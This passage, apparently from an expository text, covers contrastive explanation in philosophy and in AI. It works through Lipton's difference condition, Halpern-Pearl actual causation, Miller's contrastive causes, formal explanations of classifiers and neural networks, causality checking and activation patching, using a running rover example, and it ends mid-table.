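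Lipton suggests that people ask contrastive questions partly to make backward counterfactuals less vague. A specific foil narrows what we have to imagine, which he calls *focussing*. "Why did the rover take the slope rather than the flat road?" leaves out the possibility that the rover waited, whereas "Why did it take the slope rather than not take it?" includes it. Comparison with a real second case also holds part of the past constant, which he calls *fixing*. Suppose the rover took the slope today with its battery at 25% and its sensor reading dry. On Monday the battery was also at 25%, but the sensor read wet and the rover took the flat road. If we ask why it took the slope today but not on Monday, we hold the battery level constant, and the answer is the dry reading. On Tuesday the sensor read dry but the battery was at 60%, and the rover took the flat road. Compared with Tuesday, the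 answer is the low battery. The person asking doesn't need to know in advance what the two trips had in common.

This also explains why "rather than" seems to rule something out even when both events could have happened. According to Lipton, we would ideally compare Smith with himself in a world where he stayed healthy. We can't observe that world, so we use Jones as a substitute.

A contrastive explanation can be more useful than a complete one. On the *deductive-nomological* model, long the leading theory of explanation, one explains an event by deducing it from laws of nature and particular facts. Lipton imagines a car that belches thick black smoke and a god who gives the owner a complete deduction of the smoke. Many of the causes in that deduction also cause the car to run normally, so removing one might stop the engine. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally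 is much more likely to help the owner repair it.

### Things that did not happen

Read strictly, the difference condition requires something that was present in the case of the fact and absent in the case of the foil. But people often explain events by what did not happen. Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, give the example of milk that went off because Clover forgot to put it back in the fridge. The Queen didn't put it back either, and the milk would have stayed fresh if she had. What they call the *many absences problem* is to explain why only Clover's omission explains the sour milk.

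Lewis answered that every such absence is a cause, but most are not worth mentioning. On his view, we are alive now because there is no nerve gas in the room, but it would usually be odd to say so. Lavelle and colleagues think it is simpler not to count irrelevant absences as explanations. On their account, an explanation can also cite something absent from the history of the fact but present in the history of the foil, and the foil determines which absences count. If other people are dying of nerve gas and we are not, the absence of gas in our room may well explain why. Without a specified foil, "Why are we alive?" is not a definite question, and the absence of gas is no better an answer than the absence of earthquakes or assassins.

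This solution depends heavily on how much one puts into the foil. Suppose a houseplant died because its owner, Daisy, didn't water it. Lavelle and colleagues take the foil to be that the plant survives in Daisy's care without outside help. This foil already includes Daisy's responsibility for watering the plant, so it's no surprise that her omission is the one that matters. Their account does cover cases where responsibility plays no role, such as a meteor that narrowly missed us. But it shifts much of the problem to the choice of foil, and how listeners make that choice is a question for psychology.

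Lavelle and colleagues also argue that anyone who can explain a contrast can explain it with the fact and foil reversed. Suppose one person runs into the sea to help a swimmer while another stays on the beach. If confidence in the water explains why the first went in, a lack of confidence explains why the second stayed behind. They conclude that potentially half of all causal explanations cite an absence.

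The reversal doesn't always work when there are several differences, which is another problem Lipton leaves open. Suppose that on Wednesday the battery was at 60% and the sensor read wet, so the rover took the flat road. Today the battery is lower and the sensor reads dry, and the rover took the slope. Lavelle and colleagues would test a stated difference by removing it, with everything else the same, to see whether the outcome changes. If we change today's reading to wet, the rover takes the flat road, so the dry reading passes as an explanation of today's route. The reverse question is why the rover took the flat road on Wednesday rather than the slope. If we change Wednesday's reading to dry, the rover still takes the flat road, because the battery is at 60%. The wet reading fails the test, as does the high battery, and only the two together explain Wednesday's route.

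Some foils make no sense. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, gives the example "Why did Adam eat the apple rather than wear a red sweater?" Eric Barnes proposed in 1994 that P and Q must be possible outcomes of a single type of causal process. A decision about where to travel can end in a trip to Melbourne or Oxford, and the rover's rule can lead to the slope or the flat road, but no familiar process can end in either eating an apple or wearing a red sweater. The requirement may also help identify the corresponding event. If the process is a university's choice of whether to invite Lewis, followed by his visit, the event corresponding to the Monash invitation is an invitation from Oxford to visit. A dinner invitation, or a letter from Cambridge, belongs to a different process.

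Khalifa objects that some good contrasts are not causal, using an example from Lipton. Someone throws sticks into the air so that they spin, and a photograph shows more of them close to horizontal than close to vertical. A stick with a fixed midpoint can be horizontal in many ways, by pointing in any compass direction, but vertical in only two. This explains why the sticks are not evenly divided, but it is a geometric fact rather than a cause. Khalifa would instead require that someone could reasonably have expected the foil in the circumstances, as many people would expect the sticks to be evenly divided. Barnes's requirement is easier to apply to the rover, though, because the rule has only three outputs, while people may expect many different things of a rover.

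### Does every explanation need a foil?

*Contrastivists* hold that every explanation answers a question of the form "why P rather than Q?", even if nobody mentions Q. Their main argument is that a plain why-question is ambiguous. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, gives the example of asking why a sample of copper burned green. The question may mean green rather than yellow, burned rather than not burned, or this sample rather than another, and each version needs its own answer. Van Fraassen concluded that the general form of a why-question includes a contrast class. James Woodward reaches a similar view by treating what needs explaining as a variable, here the colour of the flame, that took one of its possible values.

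Khalifa draws contrastivism from social psychology, where an "account" is what people give when somebody challenges their conduct, such as a flatmate who left the dishes unwashed. In Khalifa's view, someone who demands an explanation is challenging what a person believes. Copernicus said that the earth moves. His critics replied that the nearer stars should then appear to shift, and they did not. He had to explain why the stars appeared fixed rather than shifting, and he answered that they were much farther away than people had thought. On this view, the fact needed explaining because of the foil. One drawback is that an explanation's success depends on what a well-run community of inquirers would have accepted at the time. Khalifa therefore counts Copernicus's explanation as successful, even though it involved false assumptions such as circular orbits.

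*Non-contrastivists* reply that a question about a contrast is just a combination of plain questions. Temple, and later John Carroll, held that to explain why P rather than Q is to explain why P and not-Q. On this account, the foil adds nothing whenever P rules out Q, since "P and not-Q" is then logically equivalent to "P". Shan gives the example of the 2016 American election. Donald Trump became president because he won a majority of the electoral votes. But someone who asks why Trump rather than Hillary Clinton became president usually wants to know why he rather than she won that majority.

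Temple's view also implies that a contrast can never be easier to explain than the fact alone, but Lipton argued that it sometimes is. He went to see the play *Jumpers* one night when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he went to *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but perhaps not why he went to *Jumpers*, since it doesn't explain why he went out. Carroll replied that the preference explains both. Gijsbers answers with the example of a person who dislikes contemporary plays and loathes older ones. This person also prefers contemporary plays, but it would be bizarre to give that preference as the reason they went to the theatre.

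David-Hillel Ruben proposed instead that one has to explain both P and how P prevented Q. Shan objects with the same case that defeats the exclusion model, since Smith's paresis did not prevent Jones's. Christopher Hitchcock makes the more promising proposal that to explain why P rather than Q is to explain P while taking for granted that either P or Q happened. If we take for granted that Lipton went to one of the two plays, his preference is enough. If we take for granted that the rover took one of its two routes, the battery must have been at 10% or more, so the explanation need not mention the charge. But as Shan points out, a contrastivist can accept all this and say that "either P or Q" is just the contrast in another form.

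Another argument for non-contrastivism is that people sometimes ask why without any foil in mind. Paul Markwick, following Paul Humphreys, says that someone may want to know what makes the copper flame green without wondering why it isn't red. A contrastivist can reply that the foil is then "not green". Ruben thinks the words "rather than not" add nothing. Gijsbers defended the contrastivist reply in 2011 because it allows a single theory to cover all explanations, but Shan quotes a later article in which Gijsbers dismisses it as an ad hoc way to save contrastivism.

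Gijsbers's earlier work also suggests that the two sides were partly arguing about different things. Gijsbers thinks the question about Smith and Jones is two questions, one about why Smith contracted paresis rather than staying free of it, and the other about why Jones stayed free of it rather than contracting it. The same general fact, that untreated syphilis leads to paresis, helps to answer both. He calls this a *contrast of parallels*. Lipton instead finds only one question here, and treats Jones as just a substitute for a healthy Smith. Carroll's theory fits contrasts of parallels well, because there are two things to explain. It fits *Jumpers* and *Candide* badly, because once we know that Lipton went to one of them, explaining why he went to *Jumpers* also explains why he did not go to *Candide*.

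According to Shan, Gijsbers tries to reconcile the two sides in the later article. A plain explanation of P would cover every possible contrast, and each contrastive explanation is a part of it. Lewis had already said something close to this. He thought every answer to a why-question gives only part of an event's causal history, and a contrast is one way to indicate which part is wanted. He also accepted why-questions without a contrast, partly because he thought a chance event has causes even when nothing explains why it happened rather than its alternative.

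For the rover, this means combining the reasons it didn't take the flat road with the reason it didn't wait. Together they explain why it took the slope rather than doing anything else it could.

Shan objects that if a plain explanation has to cover every contrast, nobody ever gives one, so there is nothing left to distinguish from contrastive explanations. This objection is fair for most events but weaker for the rover's rule, which has only three outputs, so one sentence can give the whole answer. But that sentence is complete only relative to the rule. Explaining why the battery was at 25% would involve earlier trips, the weather and the person who last charged it, with no obvious place to stop.

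Neither side has shown that its kind of explanation is the basic one. Shan points out that translating every contrastive explanation into a plain one isn't enough, because translating in the other direction may work equally well, and the choice would then be a matter of convention. Petri Ylikoski makes the weaker claim for contrastivism that we *can* analyse whatever we want to explain as a contrast, and that doing so is more fruitful. This claim is easier to defend, and it is probably enough for anyone who wants to know what the rover's battery had to do with its route.

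### Contrasts in the cause

Jonathan Schaffer went further in 2005 and argued that causation itself is contrastive. Philosophers usually treat causation as a relation between a cause and an effect. Schaffer adds an alternative to each, so the full form is "c rather than C\* causes e rather than E\*".

On Schaffer's view, the question "Did the battery level of 25% cause the rover to take the slope?" has no definite answer until someone supplies the alternatives. With a dry reading, 25% rather than 60% caused the rover to take the slope rather than the flat road, and 25% rather than 5% caused it to take the slope rather than wait. But 25% rather than 30% did not cause it to take the slope, because it would also have done so at 30%. A causal model states the range of values each variable can take, so the alternatives can be written down.

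Schaffer uses the same idea to explain how an absence can be a cause. Suppose dust makes the sensor read dry on wet ground, and nobody has cleaned it. A physical chain of events would have led from a cleaning to a wet reading, but neither happened. For Schaffer, the lack of cleaning rather than a cleaning can still cause a dry reading rather than a wet one, because that chain connects the two alternatives, the cleaning and the wet reading. Lavelle and colleagues say that this is not their view. They argue only that absences can explain, and leave open whether absences are really causes.

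Gijsbers similarly concludes that the answer to a why-question needs a contrast, just as the question does. In a standard puzzle, table salt under a "dissolving spell" is put in water and dissolves, as all such salt does. "Because it is hexed salt" is a bad explanation, since it suggests a contrast with ordinary salt, which would also have dissolved. Gijsbers then imagines a sorcerer's apprentice who mistakes some hexed salt for silicon dioxide, which doesn't dissolve, and asks why the lump has disappeared. "Because it is hexed salt" is now a good answer, because the contrast is with silicon dioxide. Similarly, "because the battery was at 25%" is a good explanation of the rover's route for someone who thought the battery was at 60%, but a misleading one for someone who thought it was at 30%.

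## Contrastive explanation in causal models

To calculate what made the difference to the rover's route, we need to write down everything the route depends on. A *structural causal model* consists of variables and equations for how each variable depends on the others. The variables in the rover's model are the battery level B (in percent), the sensor reading S and the action A. B and S come from outside the model, and the equation for A is the rover's three-line rule: A = wait if B is below 10, slope if B is from 10 to 39 and S = dry, and flat otherwise.

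A *context* assigns values to the variables determined outside the model. On the trip we want to explain, B = 25 and S = dry, so A = slope. Intervening on one variable leaves the equations for the others unchanged, so if we set S to wet, the equation for A gives A = flat.

### Actual causes

An *actual cause* is something that brought about an outcome on a particular occasion. "David's smoking caused his cancer" is a claim about an actual cause, while "smoking causes cancer" is a general claim. Lawyers often use the *but-for* test, under which X caused Y if Y would not have happened without X. The rover's low battery and dry reading both pass this test, because changing either could have put it on the flat road.

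The but-for test is too simple. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy had not thrown. Her throw fails the test, although it obviously caused the bottle to shatter. Philosophers call this *preemption*.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition in 2001 that handles such cases, and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again. In this version, X = x (one or more variables with their values) is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

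- **AC1.** X = x and φ both actually happened.
- **AC2.** There are other values x′ for X, and a set W of other variables, such that φ would not have happened if X had taken the values x′ while everything in W kept its actual value.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

AC3 removes irrelevant additions from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. AC2 is the main condition, and it reduces to the but-for test when W is empty.

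To model Suzy's case, we need variables for whether each child throws and whether each rock hits the bottle. Suzy's rock hits if she throws. Billy's hits if he throws and Suzy's does not hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits. If Suzy doesn't throw, but we hold "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value, "no", the bottle stays intact, so Suzy's throw meets AC2. If instead Billy doesn't throw, Suzy's rock still shatters the bottle, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values, so his throw is not a cause.

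Halpern defends imagining that Billy's rock misses even with nothing in its way, because people who argue that Suzy broke the bottle point to what actually happened, which is that her rock hit and Billy's did not. The earlier versions of the definition allowed W to take values it never had, so they counted some things as causes that should not be. Suppose A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead with another gun. The 2001 definition counted A's loading of the gun as a cause of the death, because it allowed one to imagine that B had fired and C had not.

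### What the asker already knows

A cause explains nothing to someone who already knows about it. Halpern and Pearl therefore defined explanation relative to the set of contexts that the asker considers possible. Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, restates their definition. X = x explains φ to an asker if:

- **EX1.** φ happens in every context the asker considers possible.
- **EX2.** In each of those contexts where X = x is true, it meets AC1 and AC2 as a cause of φ.
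- **EX3.** X is minimal.
- **EX4.** X = x is true in some of those contexts and false in others, so the asker learns something from it.

Someone who knows the rover's three lines and sees it on the slope, but can't see the battery or the sensor, can narrow the possibilities to 30 combinations. The sensor reads dry in all of them, and the battery ranges from 10% to 39%. "The sensor read dry" fails EX4, because this person can already work it out. "The battery was at 25%" passes, although any of the other 29 levels would have produced the same action. If the model recorded the battery in three bands (below 10%, 10% to 39%, and 40% or more), this person could infer the band as well, and there would be nothing left to explain.

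Most people who ask about an AI system don't know its rule. Halpern and Pearl's more general definition allows the asker to be unsure about the equations too, so an explanation can include a statement about them. Someone who can read the rover's battery level and sensor reading on a display, but has never seen the rule, mainly needs to be told the rule's second line.

### Adding the contrast

Miller extends these definitions to two kinds of contrastive question: *counterfactual* questions, about why P happened rather than a foil Q that did not, and *bi-factual* questions, about why P happened in this case when Q happened in another. Miller cites a study in which some intensive-care clinicians wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but different diagnoses. In 2021, Miller knew of no explainable AI method that answered bi-factual questions.

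For a counterfactual question, the answer is a pair, X = x and X = y, which Miller calls a *contrastive cause*. It has to meet five conditions:

- **CC1.** X = x is at least part of an actual cause of P.
- **CC2.** Q did not happen.
- **CC3.** Some intervention would create a situation in which X = y is at least part of an actual cause of Q.
- **CC4.** The two halves of the pair have no value in common. This is Miller's version of Lipton's difference condition.
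- **CC5.** X is maximal, meaning that no larger set of variables meets the other four.

A contrastive *explanation* also depends on the asker, who must accept that P happened and Q did not, and must not already know the difference the explanation cites.

Miller's main example is a program that identifies arthropods from a table of features. A bee has six legs, five eyes, compound eyes, a stinger and four wings. A fly has the same legs and eyes but no stinger and only two wings. The program outputs "unknown" for anything that doesn't match a row exactly, so having six legs is an actual cause of the output "bee". But having six legs doesn't explain why the output was "bee" rather than "fly". The contrastive causes are a stinger rather than none, and four wings rather than two.

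The rover's explanation depends on the foil. If the foil is taking the flat road, the explanation is that the battery was at 25% rather than at 40% or more, or that the sensor read dry rather than wet. If the foil is waiting, the explanation is that the battery was at 25% rather than below 10%. The sensor is irrelevant in this case because no reading can make the rover wait.

Miller's pairs don't show whether one change would be enough to alter the outcome or whether both are needed, which a user would want to know. In the rover example, either change alone would have led to the flat road. In the bee example, both changes are needed, since an animal with two wings and a stinger is "unknown". Yet both answers simply list two differences.

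The conditions themselves also have a fault. With its battery at 30% and a wet reading, the rover takes the flat road. The 30% charge is an actual cause of this, because at 5% the rover would have waited. "The battery was at 25% rather than 30%" therefore meets all five conditions as a reason for taking the slope rather than the flat road. But with the reading still dry, the rover would have taken the slope at 30% too. The fault arises because CC3 uses the ordinary definition of cause, under which the alternative to the flat road can be anything else, including waiting.

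In the same paper, Miller considers assuming that either P or Q happened, and argues that the actual causes of P then involve the same variables as the contrastive causes. If we apply CC3 under that assumption, waiting is no longer possible, and the unwanted 30% answer disappears.

For bi-factual questions, Miller replaces the hypothetical situation with the actual second case. X = y must be at least part of an actual cause of Q in that case. The two cases can also have different equations, so the definition covers a system before and after an update. If someone lowered the rover's 40% threshold to 20% between two trips with the same battery level and a dry reading, the contrastive cause would be the change in the rule.

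The same fault appears when we compare today's trip with Wednesday's (battery at 60%, wet reading, flat road). The only contrastive cause of today's route is then the battery level, because a very low battery would have kept the rover waiting on Wednesday, whereas a dry reading would have changed nothing. According to one of Miller's theorems, Wednesday's rover would have gone up the slope if its battery had been at today's 25%. But at 25% with a wet reading, the rover takes the flat road. If we assume that the rover took one of its two routes, the answer correctly includes both the battery and the sensor.

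Miller's other main example is a planner. Action 1 requires condition 1, action 2 requires condition 2, and either action achieves the goal. In one case, only condition 1 holds and the planner chooses action 1. In another, only condition 2 holds and it chooses action 2. It chose differently because the conditions were different. The goal was a cause of both choices, but it was the same each time, so it is not part of the explanation of the difference.

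In a variant, only action 2 achieves the goal, but condition 2 is false, so the planner begins with action 3, which makes condition 2 true. Someone who knows the goal and the equations asks why the planner chose action 3 rather than action 2. By Miller's definition, this question has no explanation, because the asker can infer that condition 2 was false. If the asker didn't know that action 2 needs condition 2, that dependence would be the explanation.

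Mistakes are easy to make when working these things out by hand, even in a small model. In another of the planning examples, which has only eight main variables, Miller says that the planner does not select action 2, but under the model's equations it does.

### Smallest sets of features

Computers can do this work if we express the question in logic. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) defines two kinds of explanation for a decision. An *abductive explanation* is a minimal set of input features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. A *contrastive explanation*, as the paper uses the term, is a minimal set of features that could change the decision if we let their values vary and held the other features fixed.

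On the rover's trip, neither the battery level nor the sensor reading alone guarantees that the rover takes the slope, so the only abductive explanation is the two together. Letting either one vary can change the action, so there are two contrastive explanations, the battery alone and the sensor alone. These match the two actual causes because, when a decision depends directly on inputs that don't affect one another, the contrastive explanations are exactly the sets of inputs that are actual causes under Halpern's definition.

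Fixing a set of features guarantees the decision only if it blocks every way of changing that decision, so the set must include at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. Such a set is called a *hitting set*. The abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. Ignatiev and colleagues derive this duality from Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faults. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that a feature therefore appears in some abductive explanation exactly when it appears in some contrastive one.

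A textbook example that Ignatiev and colleagues use shows how this helps. A program predicts that a user will skip long items and short follow-ups by unknown authors, and will read everything else. Given a short, new item by a known author, it predicts "reads". Changing the length alone would change the prediction, as would changing both the author and the follow-up status. The hitting sets are therefore "short and new" and "short and by a known author", and each guarantees the prediction. Working by inspection, Ignatiev and colleagues give only "short and new" and say that there is no other abductive explanation, but their own theorem also gives "short and by a known author".

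The duality applies only to the question "why not anything else?", so a question with a named foil needs a separate *targeted* version. On Wednesday's trip, releasing the battery alone is enough to change the action, because the rover could have waited. But changing the action from the flat road to the slope requires changing both the battery and the reading. If someone asked about the slope, a method that ignores the foil would return only the battery.

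### Calling a verifier

A simple way to find an abductive explanation is to fix every feature and then try to release them one by one. For the rover, we first release the battery and check whether a dry reading alone guarantees the slope. A verifier returns a counterexample, such as a battery level of 60%, so we fix the battery at 25% again. We then release the sensor and get a wet reading as a counterexample, so both features must stay in the explanation. For a neural network, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) formulates each step as a query to an off-the-shelf verifier.

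This takes one call per feature, or 784 calls for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. According to Ignatiev and colleagues, no known method avoids this linear growth in the worst case for abductive explanations, but the number of calls needed to find one contrastive explanation grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Collecting contrastive explanations and computing a hitting set therefore often takes less computation, as *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) points out, even though finding the smallest hitting set is itself a hard problem.

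Ignatiev and colleagues tested their method on tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. On six standard datasets, including loan and reoffending records, they found every explanation of both kinds for each decision, usually within seconds. The contrastive explanations tended to be smaller, and many contained only one feature.

In another experiment, a tree ensemble classified images of handwritten digits as real or generated by a neural network. For one image of a real 6, changing a single pixel near the edge was often enough to change the classification from "real" to "fake". The generator sometimes leaves grey pixels at the edges, and the classifier had apparently learned to treat these as a sign of a fake. A developer would want to know this and could not learn it from accuracy figures alone.

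Neural networks are much harder. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports that finding an optimal explanation is possible only for networks with about 20 to 60 ReLUs, far fewer than in the collision-avoidance networks that verifiers can handle. For larger networks, existing methods find explanations with a guarantee, but these may include unnecessary features. The paper proposes aiming for the best explanation that a given verifier can prove.

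*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) saves time by releasing many pixels at once. Two pixels can each be safe to release alone but not together, so the method uses linear bounds to calculate the most that each pixel could reduce the winning label's lead over its rivals. If the lead is 1.0 and each of three pixels could reduce it by at most 0.4, releasing two of them is safe, but the bounds can't show that releasing all three is. After each round, the method recomputes the bounds and tries to release more pixels.

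The table compares FAME, without its optional exact final step, with VeriX+, the best earlier method. The figures are averages per image, and a smaller explanation is better.

| Network | Features kept by VeriX+ | Seconds | Features kept by FAME | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 |
| Road signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 |
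| Road signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 |

FAME was faster on all four networks and gave smaller explanations on three. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced what they believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper kind of image classifier for which exact methods are still impractical.

These results are progress in computation, but it is less clear how much they explain. Most people couldn't use a list of 122 pixels out of 784 as a reason. The guarantee is also local, because it holds only if each released pixel changes by at most 0.05 for the digits or 0.01 for the road signs, whereas the rover's explanation covers every battery level and both readings. Such an explanation shows which pixels are enough, when held fixed, to keep the label "7" under slight noise, but not why the image is a 7 rather than a 1.

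### How much depends on the model

All these answers depend on which variables the modeller chooses. Halpern discusses an engineer who flips a railway switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on and the train arrives as planned. If one variable records which track the train took, flipping the switch did not cause the arrival. If the model instead has separate variables for "went left" and "went right", we can imagine that the engineer left the switch alone while holding "went left" at its actual value of "no". The train then goes down neither track and never arrives, so the flip counts as a cause. Halpern would rule out this answer by ranking situations according to how normal they are.

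In another case, lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to burn it down. In the simplest model, neither is a cause alone, but the two together are. If we add a variable for "the match started the fire without lightning", the lightning becomes a cause and the match does not. Halpern considers this desirable, because adding the variable shows that the modeller cares whether the lightning was responsible. That is reasonable when people model a situation to answer their own question, but more worrying when a company has to explain its system's decision to somebody else, because it could choose variables so that an embarrassing factor no longer counts as a cause. The logical definitions leave less room for this, since their variables are usually the system's own inputs, but those inputs may be pixels that mean nothing to the person asking.

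Computation time is another limit. A brute-force check of AC2 would have to try holding every possible set of other variables at their actual values, and 20 variables have about a million such sets. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is an actual cause is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Causes with several parts are even harder to check, because of AC3. Even so, the problem is easier than under the 2001 and 2005 definitions.

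Nobody can prove that any of these definitions is the right one. Halpern says so about actual cause, and thinks the best one can do is show that a definition is useful. Miller says the same about contrastive explanation, and relies on theorems showing that the definitions have properties philosophers expect. Relying on such theorems is sensible, but the Wednesday trip example shows that one can fail in a system with three outputs.

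Logicians are still trying other definitions. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, compute causes of both P and Q and compare them, and show that one version of this method gives the smallest of the existing contrastive explanations. *Rethinking Explanations* (2026) tries the most direct translation of Lipton's condition into description logics, which are formal languages for stating facts and rules about categories. It takes the statements that support P and those that would support Q, and keeps the ones that appear in only one of the two sets. The paper concludes that this is not a promising definition, and that the difference condition alone may not be enough to explain the difference between a fact and a foil.

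## Checking a causal explanation by intervention

To check an explanation that names a cause, we can change the cause and see whether the outcome changes as predicted. If the claim is instead that something made no difference, we can change it and see whether the outcome stays the same.

These checks are easy for the rover, which has only two inputs and a short rule. A model checker may return a run with thousands of steps, and it is hard to know which to change. In a neural network, the stated cause is often something internal, such as a group of numbers that supposedly records whether the ground is dry. Researchers have found ways to intervene in both cases.

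### Marking the failure on a counterexample

When a hardware design breaks a requirement, the counterexample can be so long that an engineer struggles even to find the point of failure. In *Explaining Counterexamples Using Causality*, Beer, Ben-David and colleagues (2009) treat the counterexample as a table of 0s and 1s, with a row for each signal and a column for each time step. Their tool puts a red dot on each cell that caused the first failure.

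A cell is *critical* if changing it alone would remove the failure. A cell is a cause if it is critical, or if it would become critical after changes to other cells that leave the failure in place. Only cells whose values count against the requirement can be causes. Suppose signals a, b and c must always be on, but all three are off at the first step. Turning on only one of them doesn't remove the failure. But if we first turn on b and c, the failure depends on a alone, so a is a cause, and b and c are causes by the same reasoning.

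This follows the older Halpern–Pearl definition, which lets us imagine other variables at values they never had. Under Halpern's 2015 version, the three signals would together form a single cause. The older version also lets us measure how much each cause mattered. Chockler defines the *degree of responsibility* as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the cause critical. Each of the three signals has a responsibility of 1/3. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became critical, so each winning vote has a responsibility of 1/6. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each winning vote is already critical, so its responsibility is 1.

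Finding the exact set of causes is NP-complete, so the tool uses a much faster approximation, which never misses a cause but sometimes marks an extra cell. Beer and colleagues tried it on three requirements taken from real specifications, and it marked exactly the right cells each time. It took less than 2 seconds on a run of 5,000 steps for the simplest requirement, and 70 seconds on a run of 1,000 steps for the most complicated. IBM built the method into its verification software, where the dots appear on every counterexample. Beer and colleagues report that users understand counterexamples much sooner with the dots, but they base this on experience and feedback, not a controlled comparison.

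In the rover's shortest counterexample, it takes the flat road seven times and then takes the slope on wet ground. The requirement mentions only the slope and the wet ground, so the method would mark those two facts on the eighth trip. Anyone who has read the requirement already knows this. The battery and the sensor reading would get no dots.

Leitner-Fischer and Leue (2012), in *Causality Checking for Complex System Models*, make the same criticism. If a car and a train are on a railway crossing together, the method of Beer and colleagues marks "car on crossing" and "train on crossing", but does not explain how they both got there. That explanation matters to someone who wants to fix the system, but Beer and colleagues only wanted to show a verification engineer where a run fails before somebody else debugs the design. Their method needs only the run and the requirement, so it works with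 any model checker.

Changing a cell also differs slightly from an intervention in a structural causal model, because nothing else in the table changes in response. If we change the rover's eighth trip to "not on the slope" but leave the battery at 30% and the reading at dry, we get a trip that the rover's rule would never produce.

### Causality checking

Causality checking uses the whole model of the system instead of a single run. Leitner-Fischer and Leue explain it with the railway crossing. A gate should close when a train approaches, but it can fail. The requirement is that a car and a train are never on the crossing at the same time. The method has five steps:

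1. Explore the model and sort its runs into good ones, which meet the requirement, and bad ones, which break it. In one bad run, a train approaches, a car approaches, the gate fails, the car enters and the train enters.
2. Discard every bad run that contains all the events of a shorter bad run. For example, a train may pass safely before the gate fails for a second train. The first train adds nothing, so the method discards this run.
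3. For each remaining bad run, find a good run in which the events are different. In one, the gate closes and the train enters while the car waits.
4. Look for a good run that has all the events of the bad run in the same order, plus something extra. If the car leaves before the train enters, the two are never on the crossing together. That the car *didn't* leave in time is therefore part of the cause.
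5. Compare the remaining bad runs that have the same events in different orders. The train and the car can approach in either order, so this order is not part of the cause.

The crossing model has 133 states and 47 bad runs, which the method reduces to two causes. In one, the gate fails at some point, and the car enters the crossing and is still there when the train enters. In the other, the gate works but closes when the car is already on the crossing, and again the car doesn't leave in time. An engineer might make the gate more reliable to address the first cause, but this wouldn't address the second.

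A larger example is an airbag controller from the car-parts maker TRW, which must never set off the airbag without a crash. The model has 155,464 states and 20,300 runs that violate this requirement, which the method reduces to five causes. Only one is a single fault, a short in the circuit that fires the airbag. Another is a pair of faults whose order matters. The airbag goes off if a transistor sticks in the "on" position and the firing circuit then sticks too, but not if they stick in the opposite order. The other three all include a failure of the microcontroller.

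Model checking alone took about 1 second and 26 megabytes of memory for the airbag. Also finding the causes raised this to 195 seconds and 3.5 gigabytes, or 149 seconds and 1.6 gigabytes without step 4. These figures are for a search that examined shorter runs first. A search that followed each run to its end before trying another took three times as long and needed 28 gigabytes, because it had to keep many good runs in case a shorter bad run turned up later.

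If we apply causality checking to the rover, with trips and sensor errors as the events, the cause is seven trips on the flat road, followed by a dry reading on wet ground and a trip up the slope. This is more useful than two red dots, because it includes the falling battery and the sensor error. But the model has no charger, so "nobody recharged the battery" can't be part of the cause.

Which absences count as causes depends on which events the modeller includes. An absence is part of a cause only if the missing event would have prevented the failure. This test rules out most irrelevant absences, but it doesn't solve the many absences problem. If a model of the sour milk allowed either Clover or the Queen to put the bottle back in the fridge, both omissions would pass the test, so the modeller has to exclude the Queen's action from the model.

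Leitner-Fischer and Leue's treatment of order is also open to question. They count an order as causal if it is the same in all the bad runs they compare. Their first cause for the crossing therefore includes the fact that the car approached before it entered. No car can enter without approaching first, so this order made no difference.

The original method handles only requirements that some bad state never occurs, so it would not apply to "the rover always sets out again eventually". *Causality for General LTL-definable Properties* (2019) extends it to such requirements. Leitner-Fischer (2015), in *Causality Checking of Safety-Critical Software and Systems*, adds component failure rates so that an engineer can calculate how probable each combination of causes is.

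### Activation patching

A neural network has *activations*, the numbers its units output while it processes an input, rather than a list of events like "the gate fails". *Activation patching* copies some activations from one run of the network into another.

Suppose we train a network to drive the rover. It gives each action a score and takes the action with the highest one. We want to know which part of the network made it choose the slope rather than the flat road when the battery was at 25% and the sensor read dry. We run it once on this input (the *clean* run) and once with a wet reading (the *corrupted* run). We then repeat the corrupted run, but give one component the activations it had in the clean run. Let D be the slope's score minus the flat road's. The usual measure, as given in the software documentation page *A01 — Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, is

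patching score = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted).

If D is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 after patching, the score is (2.5 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.75. Restoring this one component reverses three-quarters of the drop in D.

This is a contrastive question in numerical form. The replacement input and the two outputs we compare together determine the foil, so changing either can change the answer. For example, suppose one component of the network carries the sensor reading, another carries the battery level, and the scores change only when the action does. The clean input always has a battery level of 25% and a dry sensor reading.

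| Corrupted input | Outputs compared | Score for the reading component | Score for the battery component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, wet | Slope and flat road | 1 | 0 |
| 60%, dry | Slope and flat road | 0 | 1 |
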